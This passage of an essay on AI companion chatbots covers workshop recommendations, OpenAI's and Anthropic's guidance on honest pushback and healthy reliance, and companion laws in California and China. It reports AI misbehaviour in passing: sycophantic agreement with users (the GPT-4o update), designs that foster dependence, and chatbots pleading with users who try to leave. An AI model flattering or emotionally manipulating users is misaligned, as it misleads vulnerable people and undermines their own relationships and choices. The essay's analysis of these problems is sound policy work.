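Linthicum reports that participants in the Stanford workshop on companions disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster, and about where protecting adults becomes paternalism. They came closer to agreeing that companions should help people practise human connection rather than replace it. That recommendation favours some pushback, since an agreeable partner gives little practice, as the medical students' overly friendly patients showed.

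The report recommends that companies build safeguards and resist pressure to maximise engagement, that academics produce long-term evidence and shared benchmarks, and that policymakers set standards for liability and age checks. It favours age checks on the device over separate checks in every app, but acknowledges that no trusted system for this exists at scale. Reliable age checks would ease the dispute about paternalism, because companies could be firmer with a thirteen-year-old than with an adult.

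### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's guidance has moved towards the fifth form of pushback. CentrumXP's *Modele OpenAI beda lepiej wspierac zdrowie psychiczne i kontakt ze swiatem zewnetrznym* reports that the company announced in 2025 that its models would encourage contact with the outside world, partly because some people had become emotionally dependent on chatbots.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 revision, which rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, which seems to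 cover Owen as well as Ruth.

Other changes could work against pushback. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that the revision drops most of the detailed guidance on style, and that style should now follow users' preferences more closely. A user who prefers a soothing style might also get soothing content. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI also removed passages on kindness and on loving humanity, which he does not regard as matters of style. The document also describes an aim, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

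Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on character and less on rules, as Mowshowitz points out. Its test for acceptable reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude can just write code for someone who has no wish to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution's standard of honesty is stricter than that of ordinary manners. Claude should avoid even white lies, so it should not tell Ruth that she did nothing wrong merely to comfort her.

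Both companies' written policies therefore endorse honest disagreement and pointing users towards other people. Neither policy aims to toughen users with difficulty for its own sake. Judging by the GPT-4o update and Claude's record on relationships, the models' behaviour differs more from the policies than the policies differ from each other.

### What the law requires

Laws on companions mostly require warnings and safeguards. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user to take a break, and repeat that it is not human, at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue.

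The break reminder is a weak limit because the teenager can dismiss it and carry on. An earlier version of the bill went further against designs that foster dependence by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines also use. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for humanlike AI services. The proposal barred providers from designing services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and required emotional companions to offer an easy way to exit and not obstruct users who want to leave. The exit requirement would rule out many of the pleading replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

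Neither text requires a chatbot to disagree with its user about how to treat a friend, and such a duty would be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether an app reminds a child to take a break or begs people to stay. But the inspector would have to decide whether Ruth had wronged Owen before finding that a chatbot should have contradicted her. A duty to test for sycophancy and publish the results would be more workable, because auditors could reuse Klem and Peters's paired accounts of quarrels.
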